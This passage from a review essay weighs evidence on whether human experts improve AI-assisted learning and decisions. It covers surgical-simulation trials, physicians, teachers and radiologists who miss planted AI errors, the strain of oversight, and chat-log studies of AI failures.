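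ICEMS also scored the operations, from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. On the fifth attempt, students with a script-reading human scored 0.23 points higher than those with the AI tutor, and students with a personalised expert scored 0.26 higher, so nearly all of the benefit came with the human voice. On the sixth attempt, however, overall scores did not differ significantly. In the realistic operation, the averages were −0.35 with the AI tutor, −0.32 with the script-reading human and −0.14 with the personalised expert, so the human voice added 0.03 points and the expert's judgement added 0.18.

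In *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary on the trial, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman write that the human voice improved students' engagement and that the script-reading group also did better in the realistic operation. But the trial didn't measure engagement, and the difference in the realistic operation was 0.03 points, which could easily be due to chance. Their criticism that the researchers should have recorded the instructors' tone and wording is fair, since either could explain the results on the fifth attempt.

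The separation of voice from judgement is also flawed, because one resident taught everyone in the personalised group and two others taught the script-reading group. Some of the apparent effect of expert judgement may be due to that one resident being a good or intimidating teacher.

### The predicted relief did not appear

The researchers registered their predictions before recruiting anyone. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Surgical Simulation Performance*, a copy of the registration, they expected instruction in both human groups to cause fewer negative emotions and less cognitive load than the AI tutor. The table compares the personalised expert with the AI tutor at the end of the session. "Activating" emotions rouse people, and "deactivating" emotions calm or subdue them.

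| Outcome | Scale | Personalised expert compared with AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative activating emotions (fear, frustration) | 7-point | 0.42 higher (95% CI 0.01 to 0.82) |
| Negative deactivating emotions (disappointment, boredom) | 7-point | No significant difference |
| Positive deactivating emotions (relief, relaxation) | 7-point | No significant difference |
| Intrinsic load | 5-point | 0.56 higher (95% CI 0.18 to 0.94) |
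| Extraneous load | 5-point | No significant difference |
| Germane load | 5-point | No significant difference |

Both significant differences go in the opposite direction to the prediction. Giglio and colleagues report no significant difference in cognitive load or emotion between the script-reading group and the AI tutor group. This is weak evidence that a human voice makes no difference, because with groups of this size, a difference must be about 0.74 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

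The rise in intrinsic load is the firmer of the two results, at roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Everyone did the same operation, so the extra load presumably came from what the expert said. An expert who explains why a vessel is bleeding gives the student more to think about than a fixed command does. These students also operated better, so the extra load may have been worthwhile. Language may have contributed too. Giglio (2025) notes in the master's thesis on the trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Surgical Simulation Performance*, that many participants weren't native English speakers. But the effort of following an instructor's improvised English ought to count as extraneous load, which didn't differ.

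The emotional difference is less certain, because its confidence interval almost reaches zero and it was one of many comparisons. It was also small, at 0.42 points, or 7% of the scale's range, and average ratings of negative activating emotions stayed in the lower part of the scale in every group. Giglio attributes the difference largely to fear, so it provides little evidence about frustration, the emotion that studies of chatbot errors usually measure.

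Evaluation apprehension is one possible explanation for why a helpful expert left students more afraid. But a resident also watched the students in the script-reading group, who showed no significant rise in fear compared with the AI tutor's group.

The timing of the questionnaire suggests another explanation. Students rated their emotions after the realistic operation, which they performed without feedback. Negative activating emotions had risen in all three groups by the end of practice, but after the realistic operation they remained significantly above their starting level only in the personalised group. Students who had come to depend on an expert may have been afraid to operate without one. If so, the trial gives no reason to think that having an expert is stressful. A questionnaire straight after the fifth attempt, the last one with help, would have provided some evidence on this.

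Whatever caused the fear, few students wanted less human help. When the researchers asked all 87 students how they would prefer to learn surgical skills, 70 chose feedback from both a human and an AI.

### Remote and in-person instructors in earlier trials

An earlier trial from the same centre did find that a human instructor calmed students. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) assigned 70 students to an AI tutor called the Virtual Operative Assistant, a human instructor who watched remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, or no feedback. Students received help during the five-minute breaks between operations.

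The researchers expected the AI tutor to cause stronger negative emotions and a higher cognitive load, and found neither. Negative activating emotions fell by 0.59 points across all students over the session, and no type of load differed between groups. But during training, students with an instructor felt more relieved and relaxed, scoring 0.75 points higher than those with the AI tutor (95% CI 0.19 to 1.31) and 0.71 points higher than those with no feedback. Since the instructor group also scored higher than the no-feedback group, its advantage wasn't simply due to the AI tutor making people tense.

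Feeling calmer was not associated with higher scores. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the instructor's students finished practice at −0.62, no better than students with no feedback (−0.56), while the AI tutor's students reached 0.14. ICEMS may have favoured the AI tutor's students, because the tutor taught four of the 16 measurements used to calculate the score. Human raters who didn't know which group a student was in found no significant difference between the AI tutor's students and the instructor's.

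Students may have relaxed in 2022 but not in 2025 because the 2022 instructor talked to them during breaks, which gave them time to recover, while the 2025 instructor interrupted them with corrections during the simulated brain surgery. This is only a guess, because the trials also differed in whether the instructor was in the room and in what the instructor knew.

*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared ICEMS with in-person instructors. Some of the 97 students had help from ICEMS or an instructor during and after the practice operations, while the rest saw only their scores afterwards. The researchers predicted that the AI and the instructors would produce a similar load. Intrinsic and germane load didn't differ significantly, but extraneous load was higher with the AI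 (median 1.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.13 with instructors; p = 0.005).

Both groups reported almost no extraneous load, so this result is less important than its low p-value makes it look. Students taught by the AI may have found its commands and ten-second clips of their mistakes slightly harder to follow than an instructor who could explain and demonstrate a strategy. Yilmaz and colleagues reported no results on emotion.

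In one trial, the human instructors did not have the AI's data, and their students scored 0.33 points lower than the AI's students on the last practice attempt. In the 2025 trial, the instructors did have that data, and the AI's students scored lowest on that attempt.

| Human help | Load compared with the AI tutor | Emotion compared with the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Remote instructor, between operations (2022) | No significant difference | More relief and relaxation during training |
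| Instructor in the room, during and after operations (2024) | Slightly lower extraneous load | Not reported |
| Resident reading the AI's script (2025) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Resident adapting feedback to the AI's data (2025) | Higher intrinsic load | More fear after the session |

### Two meta-analyses that appear to disagree

Two meta-analyses seem to reach opposite conclusions about load. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) found higher extraneous load with AI tutoring. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) found slightly lower overall load with AI coaching. In the table, a positive number means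 load was higher with the AI.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials shared by both | Fazlollahi (2022), Giglio (2025) | Fazlollahi (2022), Giglio (2025) |
| Third trial | Yilmaz (2024) | Sun and Liu (2025) |
| Intrinsic load | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.01) | −0.27 (−0.52 to −0.03) |
| Extraneous load | 0.23 (0.05 to 0.41) | −0.10 (−0.52 to 0.31) |
| Germane load | −0.05 (−0.10 to −0.01) | −0.21 (−0.44 to 0.01) |
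| All three combined | Not reported | −0.17 (−0.32 to −0.01) |

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing one type of load with a mixture of all three. The direction of the difference is the same in both analyses for intrinsic and germane load. The results conflict only for extraneous load, where the confidence intervals overlap from 0.05 to 0.31, so a small increase with the AI would be consistent with both.

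The choice of the third trial explains much of the rest. When Hanna and colleagues left out Yilmaz's trial, the difference in extraneous load fell to 0.13 (−0.14 to 0.39) and was no longer significant. Their figures imply that they used a difference of about 0.3 points for that trial, five times the gap between its published medians. Both numbers could be right if a minority of students found the AI very hard to follow, because those students would raise the mean but barely change the median. Instead of Yilmaz's trial, Shah and colleagues included one by Sun and Liu, in which 82 third-year students learned from a different AI system or a human tutor.

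The combined estimate from Shah and colleagues is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Every student rated all three types of load, but the width of the interval implies that the analysis treated these ratings as coming from different people. A positive correlation of only about 0.15 between each student's ratings would widen the interval enough to include zero. A lower total also isn't clearly an improvement, because part of the reduction was in germane load, the effort that goes into learning.

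Hanna and colleagues' intervals for intrinsic and germane load look too narrow. For 171 students, the germane interval implies that ratings typically varied by only about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, while the interval for intrinsic load in Giglio's trial implies about 0.74. Someone may have entered standard errors as standard deviations, which would make a trial look far more precise than it was. Hanna and colleagues base their main conclusion about load on the interval for extraneous load, which doesn't have this problem.

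The more serious limitation for estimating the effect of experts is that neither analysis includes Giglio's personalised expert, who raised intrinsic load by 0.56 points. Shah and colleagues excluded feedback that combined an AI with an expert, so their "human tutor" in that trial was the resident reading the AI's script. The group sizes in Hanna and colleagues' analysis show that they made the same choice. For this trial, both analyses therefore compare an AI's voice with a human voice and leave out the expert's judgement.

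Shah and colleagues also pooled ratings of emotion. Negative activating emotions were about the same with an AI as with a human (−0.05, 95% CI −0.19 to 0.09), and relief and relaxation were slightly higher with the AI (0.16, 0.03 to 0.28). The second result seems to contradict the remote instructor's calming effect in 2022, a difference of 0.75 points. But the pooled results were consistent across trials, which would be very unlikely if they included that difference. The analysis probably used ratings from another point in the session, so the instructor's calming effect may have been real but brief.

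### Side effects of learning from an AI alone

These trials come closest to examining harm from a flawed AI in a follow-up of the 2022 students. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the 23 students who had learned from the Virtual Operative Assistant with the 23 who had received no feedback, and both groups with 14 practising neurosurgeons.

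An algorithm chose the AI tutor's curriculum. From 270 measurements of an operation, it picked the four that best identified experts: the rate of bleeding, the distance between the instruments, and the force and acceleration of the non-dominant hand. The researchers then examined 180 of the 270 measurements and found that 52 outside the curriculum had changed in the AI's students but not in the other students. If nothing had changed, testing 180 measurements without a correction would produce about nine false positives, so chance is unlikely to explain all 52.

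The AI's lessons had some welcome side effects. Its students removed less healthy tissue and kept their instruments under closer control, reaching the neurosurgeons' standard on both. But the lessons also slowed them down on two measures, taking them further from expert performance. By the end, their dominant hand moved about 6.5 millimetres a second more slowly than that of students with no feedback, a gap equal to nearly half the neurosurgeons' average speed. They also removed the tumour more slowly, by about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate.

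Each of the AI's four targets was a real mark of expertise, and none of its instructions was false. The harm came from what the targets left out. A student is much less likely to notice such an omission than a wrong price quoted by a chatbot. She passes the AI's tests, so she has no reason to be frustrated.

The researchers reasonably suggest that human experts may need to intervene, but this comparison can't show that they would help, because neither group of students had a human instructor. It also didn't measure cognitive load or emotion. Even whether the students got worse depends on who is judging, since human raters in the 2022 trial gave the AI's students higher marks for economy of movement than students who got no feedback.

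### What the trials leave unknown about wrong output

No student in these trials had to recover from an instruction the researchers knew to be wrong, as students do when they work from faulty AI-written cases. The extra fear and load with the personalised expert therefore come from a comparison of two kinds of help that both worked, and don't show whether the expert would have made an AI mistake easier to bear. If the expert's presence does raise fear by 0.42 points when the AI is right, the expert would have to reduce the fear caused by an error by more than 0.42 points for students to be less afraid than with the AI alone.

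The two human roles would probably also have different effects if the AI were wrong. A resident who reads out a false command passes the error on and may make it more believable, while one who is free to choose what to say can ignore the command or explain why it is wrong. Even if the AI and the script-reading resident get similar results when the commands are right, they may not when the commands are wrong.

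Even the performance scores would be hard to interpret, because ICEMS both prompted the feedback and marked the operations. If one of its benchmarks were wrong, following its bad advice would raise students' scores. Independent human raters, as in the 2022 and 2024 trials, would be essential.

Researchers could easily adapt the 2025 trial to test AI errors. One of the six commands is "Try to decrease the amount of force you are applying with your bipolar", and another is to apply more force. Researchers could swap these two commands for a random half of the students in each group, at no risk to any patient. They would need to measure cognitive load and emotion straight after the affected operation and ask students whether they had noticed anything wrong.

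## Studies of experts who miss AI errors or make their own

Experts who are supposed to protect users from AI errors usually have to identify the wrong outputs themselves, unlike the instructors in the surgical trials, who had no wrong AI commands to catch, and the rice-cooker agent, whose corrections were written in advance. In several experiments, doctors and teachers missed many of the errors they were supposed to find.

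### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The physicians read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had set the advice themselves. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

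The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, only slightly better than chance. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time.

A randomly chosen half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves, but it didn't improve accuracy. In the last block, physicians who answered first scored 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. The initial answers of those who answered first hadn't become detectably less accurate, so these physicians were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

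This doesn't establish that judging first is harmful, because the gap of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 and could be due to chance in that block alone. The pattern across all four blocks, however, did differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.037). Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found one that compared the two orders, in which clinicians also did better when they saw the AI's advice first.

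Few of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned its decline unprompted, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Physicians who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers, though these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

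The experiment has several limits. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were medical students in their final year and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience made no detectable difference to the results. The participants couldn't examine a patient or look up other information. The AI always declined in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the fall in accuracy.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the mismatch and the wrong advice. But physicians who judged first saw the same mismatched pictures before giving their initial answers, and those answers didn't get detectably worse, so the advice was probably the main cause in that group.

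The results also show that human review can make a good AI's answers worse. The more accurate the AI is, the better a reviewer has to be to improve on it. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who reviewed its advice were right only 81% of the time, so patients would have done better with the AI's unreviewed answers. In the later blocks, the physicians were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians judging without it.

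### What teachers corrected and what they let pass

Heart sounds are hard to judge, so some physicians may not have known the right answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) avoided this problem by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in their own subject, along with a list of which of its five answers were correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a human colleague or an AI, and each teacher then gave the mark they thought it deserved.

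The 5 was always wrong by three points. For half of the teachers it was too harsh, because four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. For the other half it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one:

| | Average distance, "human" mark | Average distance, "AI" mark | Share of the three-point error left |
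|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 46% human, 53% AI |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | 64% human, 60% AI |

Teachers partly corrected every kind of error, but they corrected harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points (95% CI 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. Without adjustment, the average increase was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

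When marks were too lenient, the label saying who had given them made no detectable difference to how much teachers corrected them. Goulas and colleagues write at one point that scepticism about the AI led teachers to correct lenient marks fully, but on average teachers left about three-fifths of the error in place, whatever the label. They left less of the error in place when marks were too harsh.

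The label also explains only a small part of the problem. When teachers were told that a harsh mark came from a colleague, they still left nearly half of the error uncorrected, even though they had the list of correct answers. Most of what they let pass was therefore due to seeing an existing mark, whatever its source, and an expert checking another person's work would be influenced in the same way. Busy teachers marking real essays without a list might follow the AI more closely or think harder for themselves.

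The reason teachers deferred to a harsh AI is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as capable and responsible, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less capable than a human colleague, whether it was harsh or lenient. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying those marks.

In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says of the teachers, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The label had a significant effect only among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. But the differences between these teachers and the others are uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing who should supervise an AI.

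### How much experience protects an expert

Greater expertise seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice. Jackson and colleagues report that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow it, but this finding comes from only two of their 45 studies. The harm from wrong advice is better established, since clinicians' performance fell in nine of the ten studies that tested its effect. Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians at every level of experience may fail to recognise wrong advice.

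A mammography experiment gives an idea of the size of the protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

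| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The groups were small, and the test was unusually severe because the AI made no errors at first and then erred on 30% of cases.

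Experts may also resist wrong advice because they follow AI advice less often in general, rather than because they spot errors. In Jackson and colleagues' review, experts followed AI advice less often in five of the ten studies that examined the question. Such experts would also reject correct advice, as laypeople did in the second-opinion experiments.

Fluent explanations may mislead experts less than they mislead laypeople. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, used an AI to diagnose skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, but physicians didn't show this pattern. A doctor who reads a chatbot's answer with a patient could therefore help by being harder to persuade, even if the doctor also misses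 some errors.

### When the expert makes the error

Experts also make their own errors, and an AI may catch them. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in medicine and combined the results with data from the course-planning experiment described earlier. In the new experiment, 166 people imagined being patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made either no errors or two, such as losing sight of the vein. Depending on the condition, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or had an AI monitoring it automatically. The AI was always right, and every scan ended successfully.

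Across both settings (323 participants in total), the expert's errors lowered every rating of the expert. Overall trust in the expert averaged 79 out of 100 without errors and 68 with them. Participants' agreement that they had "a good feeling when relying on" the expert fell from 5.63 to 4.76 on a seven-point scale.

The errors had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. None of the three measures of trust in the expert and AI as a team changed significantly either, but two came close (p = 0.062 and p = 0.078), so the errors may have slightly damaged trust in the team. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the errors affected trust in the expert more than trust in the AI.

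Seeing an AI watch the technician made patients more comfortable. The table shows average comfort with relying on the technician in the medical experiment, from 1 to 7:

| | No errors | Two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Technician uses a reference book | 4.56 | 4.10 |
| Technician asks the AI | 5.07 | 4.30 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

People whose technician made two errors under automatic monitoring were, on average, more comfortable than people whose technician worked without an AI and made none. That difference could be due to chance, but the type of checking had a clear overall effect (p < 0.001). The medical technician also seemed more expert under automatic monitoring than under either of the other arrangements, but there was no such difference in course planning. A few participants said that a technician who asked the AI for help seemed unsure or inexperienced.

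The AI was always right, so this extra comfort was justified. But patients couldn't have known that, and they would presumably have felt much the same if it had missed both errors. They were comforted by seeing that a check existed. When a human supervises an AI, most users also know only that the check exists.

### The strain on the overseer

An expert who takes over the work of finding errors may also take on its strain. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds to read each answer and check its mark.

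Most of them began by marking every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they later judged inefficient. One said, "You still had to read everything". Members of three of the four groups felt they were doing extra work, and members of two felt frustrated. Others reported stress, confusion, boredom or a sense of being useless. One group linked its bad experience to feeling responsible for any errors, because a person has to answer for a grade. One member said, "we can't say it is the AI".

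Some of the strain came from correcting the AI. One participant looked for answers with full marks because these seemed the most efficient to check, then felt guilty about taking points away from students. Another thought overly high marks did students no harm. Such reactions may help explain why the Greek teachers left more of the lenient error uncorrected than of the harsh one.

Some participants also saw benefits in oversight. One felt less lonely and more secure about making decisions because the AI shared the responsibility, and another enjoyed looking for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. Several groups wanted the software to show how confident the AI was in each mark, so that they could start with the doubtful ones. That would reduce their load but also direct their attention away from errors the AI made with high confidence.

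These workshops can't show how much strain oversight causes. Participants did the task once, and the researchers didn't use a workload scale or compare the task with ordinary grading, which can also be tedious. Faas and colleagues expect bad experiences to grow worse over longer periods, but they didn't test this. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians lost confidence in their own judgement as the AI got worse, which suggests one way this could happen.

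Even if oversight shifts strain from users to experts, the total may still fall. One overseer who catches a wrong answer in a store's help pages could spare thousands of shoppers from having to find it themselves. When each overseer helps only one user, as when a doctor reviews a single patient's result, a reduction is much less certain. A study that measures only users' load and frustration would overstate the benefit because it leaves out the strain shifted to overseers.

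### When a calmer user is no safer

An expert could reassure a user and still leave her exposed to the same errors, or more of them, if she relaxes her own checks. Suppose that she would catch a share *u* of the AI's errors on her own, but only a smaller share *v* once she knows that an expert is checking. If the expert and the user catch errors independently, she is safer only if the share that the expert catches is greater than

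(*u* − *v*) / (1 − *v*).

If a shopper would notice half of a chatbot's errors alone but only a tenth with an expert present, the expert must catch more than 44% of the errors for the two together to catch more than the shopper would alone. If both mainly catch the obvious errors, the expert may need to catch more than half. The very experienced radiologists' success rate with wrong suggestions, 45.5%, would barely pass the 44% threshold, and the inexperienced radiologists' 19.8% would fall far below it.

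Users who can't check an AI's answer themselves, such as patients who can't read their own mammograms, have no checks to give up when an expert reviews it. Even an expert who catches few errors may therefore help them. Their main risk is that the expert replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as the physicians must sometimes have done when the heart-sound AI was 90% accurate. Patients may also be less inclined to question a wrong result or ask for another test once a doctor has confirmed it.

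False reassurance is most likely when nothing later reveals the error to the user. A student who gets 6 for work that deserved 8 may never find out, and a teacher's approval makes the mark look more reliable than if it came from the AI alone. The shopper, by contrast, sees at the checkout that the ¥279 price was false, whatever the agent told her. False reassurance is also more likely when the expert relies on the same evidence as the AI, which weakens any second opinion, or has only seconds to check each answer.

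Frustration scores would not reveal this problem, because users may be as calm when an expert approves a wrong answer as when the expert corrects it. Researchers, or a company that advertises human supervision, could measure how often experts miss errors by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and counting how many reach the user.

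## Surveys, interviews and records of everyday use

Researchers study everyday use by asking people what happened or reading their conversations with the AI. These sources cover real courses, complaints and work. But because researchers don't plant errors in the AI's output or randomly assign who gets an expert's help, these sources seldom separate the expert's contribution from other influences.

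### Medical students who presented AI-written cases

Banerjee, Haddad and colleagues (2026), in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, studied a first-year course with 81 medical students in Dubai. In groups of four, the students used ChatGPT, Bard and similar tools to write cases about imaginary patients, such as a diabetic with unexplained fatigue, and presented them in tutorials. Lecturers had to check that each case was correct, fitted the course and left out treatment decisions.

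Students couldn't always get a lecturer's help before a presentation, and lecturers often found the mistakes only during or after it. The lecturers then corrected these students' errors in front of the class.

After course grades were released, 60 students completed a questionnaire, and 30 of them joined one of three focus groups, divided into high, average and below-average performers. Students from another year led the discussions so that participants could speak freely about their lecturers. All three groups described stress about whether the AI's content was correct. One average performer said, "my case had an inaccuracy that the professor caught and that is very stressful".

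High performers checked the AI against lectures and textbooks. They more often treated unfamiliar material as a chance to learn ahead, though some found it overwhelming too. Average performers wanted lecturers to review the cases in advance. Below-average performers reported the strongest frustration. This fits cognitive load theory, since students who know less have more trouble judging an answer. But each level had only one group, so a few outspoken students could account for the differences. The below-average group also complained of vague instructions, topics the course hadn't reached yet and having to learn several cases per topic for the exam.

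In the questionnaire, 58% said that AI tools had largely or completely reduced their academic stress. The question covered academic stress in general, so this result is compatible with the focus groups. A student can save hours on assignments by using AI and still dread presenting its mistakes.

The study can't isolate the lecturers' effect because every student had the same lecturers. The 79 students in the comparison group, who took the course in 2019, also had lecturers, but they worked without AI on cases that lecturers had prepared. Banerjee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of AI, group work, writing the cases and expert checking. But they suggest that the checking was probably what made the course valuable, and that students used AI more boldly because they knew an expert would review the result. The focus groups suggest that knowing this also frightened some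 students. The paper describes the tutorials as ungraded in one place and graded in another, so it is unclear how much these students had to fear.

The average performers asked for an earlier check, as in Dang and Nguyen's economics course, where a teaching assistant approved the AI materials before students saw them. Students also liked Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources, because they could verify its claims themselves. Better sources might therefore relieve some of the same anxiety without an expert.

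### Whom people turn to when a chatbot fails

Earlier interviews show in more detail how people look for help. Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024) interviewed 23 people in the UK for *When chatbots fail* between January and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Many of the failures participants described, such as a chatbot that kept offering the same two useless options, were more like the failures of older chatbots than like hallucinations.

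Anger was the most common emotion. People also felt frustrated by pointless answers and betrayed by chatbots that had posed as humans. Some described feeling resigned after trying everything the chatbot offered, which the researchers call "passive defeat". One woman was annoyed that a tool meant to make things easier forced her to "engage your mind a little bit more", which suggests that the mental effort was part of the annoyance.

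People often sought comfort and solutions from different sources. They saw no point in venting to a computer, so they vented to family and friends. One participant, whom the researchers call Amelia, said it helped to voice her frustration to her husband and mother, who didn't need to know anything about chatbots to comfort her. To solve the problem, people contacted a human agent or complained to the company.

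Reaching an agent could add to the strain. Emily, who wanted a refund, had to start again because nobody had updated her file. Participants did not have to start again with the rice-cooker agent. Other interviewees suspected that companies used chatbots to keep customers away from staff, so a help button that doesn't connect them to anyone would probably make them angrier.

Some people wanted a human for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Sophia hoped to persuade her insurer to pay for treatment of a chronic condition, but the chatbot could only answer yes or no. A human agent might have had the authority to make an exception, a benefit that experiments on corrected facts don't measure.

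Participants who understood chatbots or had worked in customer service were more forgiving. Others avoided chatbots afterwards, even those of companies that had never let them down.

### A survey of expected effort and negative emotion

For *Exploring the determinants of AIGC usage intention based on the extended AIDUA model*, Bai and Yang (2025) surveyed 968 users of ChatGPT or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system. They fitted a structural equation model, which works like Chen and colleagues' path model. People who expected AI to take more effort reported more anxiety, frustration and irritation (β = 0.493). Those who reported more of these emotions were less inclined to keep using AI (β = −0.256).

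If two people expect the same performance from AI but one expects it to take one standard deviation more effort, the model predicts that her negative emotions will be about half a standard deviation stronger. Multiplying the coefficients (0.493 × −0.256 = −0.126) gives a predicted intention to use AI that is about an eighth of a standard deviation lower.

Like the path model, this one relies on a single questionnaire, so it doesn't establish that effort causes the emotions or that the emotions discourage people. The researchers chose the direction of each arrow in the model, but the emotions could also affect expected effort, since anxious people may expect everything to take more effort. A third factor, such as a lack of technical confidence or a history of bad answers, could also produce both the expected effort and the distress. Good statistical fit doesn't show that the arrows point the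 right way, because a model with some of them reversed may fit the same data equally well.

The measures also overlap. One of the emotion questions is about annoyance at having to repeat operations, so the emotion score partly measures effort. The effort questions are about how easy the tool is to learn and use, not the mental work of dealing with a wrong answer. They include "This technology is very easy to use", so a high score means more effort only if the researchers reversed the scores. They probably did, since people who found a tool enjoyable or transparent scored lower on expected effort.

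Another reason for caution is that the paper dates the survey to March and April 2023, but 435 of the respondents used DeepSeek, which released its first model in November 2023. Either the dates or the description of the sample must be wrong.

The survey had no question about whether anyone had helped the respondent. The closest measure was social influence, which combined encouragement from friends, family and colleagues with social media and fashion. It was only weakly associated with lower expected effort (β = −0.135).

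### What chat records contain

Chat records don't depend on memory or on how people interpret a questionnaire. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the consumer website of Claude, Anthropic's AI, sampled at random between 25 April and 9 May 2026. An AI labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of them, to protect privacy. They found friction, meaning some breakdown in the collaboration, in 49.7% of conversations. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of those.

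Friction includes much more than AI error. According to *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article about the study, users caused 19.4% of the friction, mostly by explaining too little. The AI caused 38.6%, through things it couldn't do or made up, and the rest had no single cause. If these are shares of the conversations with friction, the AI alone caused friction in about 19% of all conversations (0.497 × 0.386). Some friction was useful because it led users to clarify what they wanted or to learn something.

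Illingworth reports that challenging the AI's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time and correcting a specific factual error 76.8%, and ranks rephrasing the request near the bottom because it failed 19.8% of the time. But if every attempt either failed or was productive, rephrasing was productive 80.2% of the time, about as often as the other two strategies. Users also chose their own strategies, so those who challenged the AI's reasoning may have known more about the subject or had an easier problem to fix.

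Chat records do not show whether a user also consulted an expert, such as a colleague beside her or a lawyer she phoned afterwards. This matters most for high-stakes tasks, where 21% of users mainly asked for explanations, compared with 11% at the next level of stakes down, and 52% reworked the AI's output, compared with 60%. The difference may mean that users were deferring to the AI, or that they were preparing to discuss its answer with a professional.

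The records are also a poor measure of cognitive load. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, but a longer conversation may reflect a bigger task, greater interest or a struggle with bad answers. The AI's labels are uncertain too. For each type of label, Shao and colleagues compared the AI's judgements with their own on ten conversations from another dataset, and revised the instructions until the two agreed completely. Even if the AI had then labelled ten new conversations perfectly, its true accuracy could still be about 70%.

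Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched 168,563 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 for failures that users didn't mention. An AI had labelled the conversations. About 18% failed to achieve the user's goal, though current models would probably fail less often. In 78% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, such as a complaint or correction.

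The two studies count different things, which may be why this seems to contradict the finding that users usually try to recover. A false answer that a user quietly accepts may never be counted as friction. Many of the ChatGPT users also sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 54.7%.

A user who says nothing about an error may still have noticed it, closed the chat in annoyance and asked somebody else. Failures were more often visible in software development, probably because faulty code tends to stop working.

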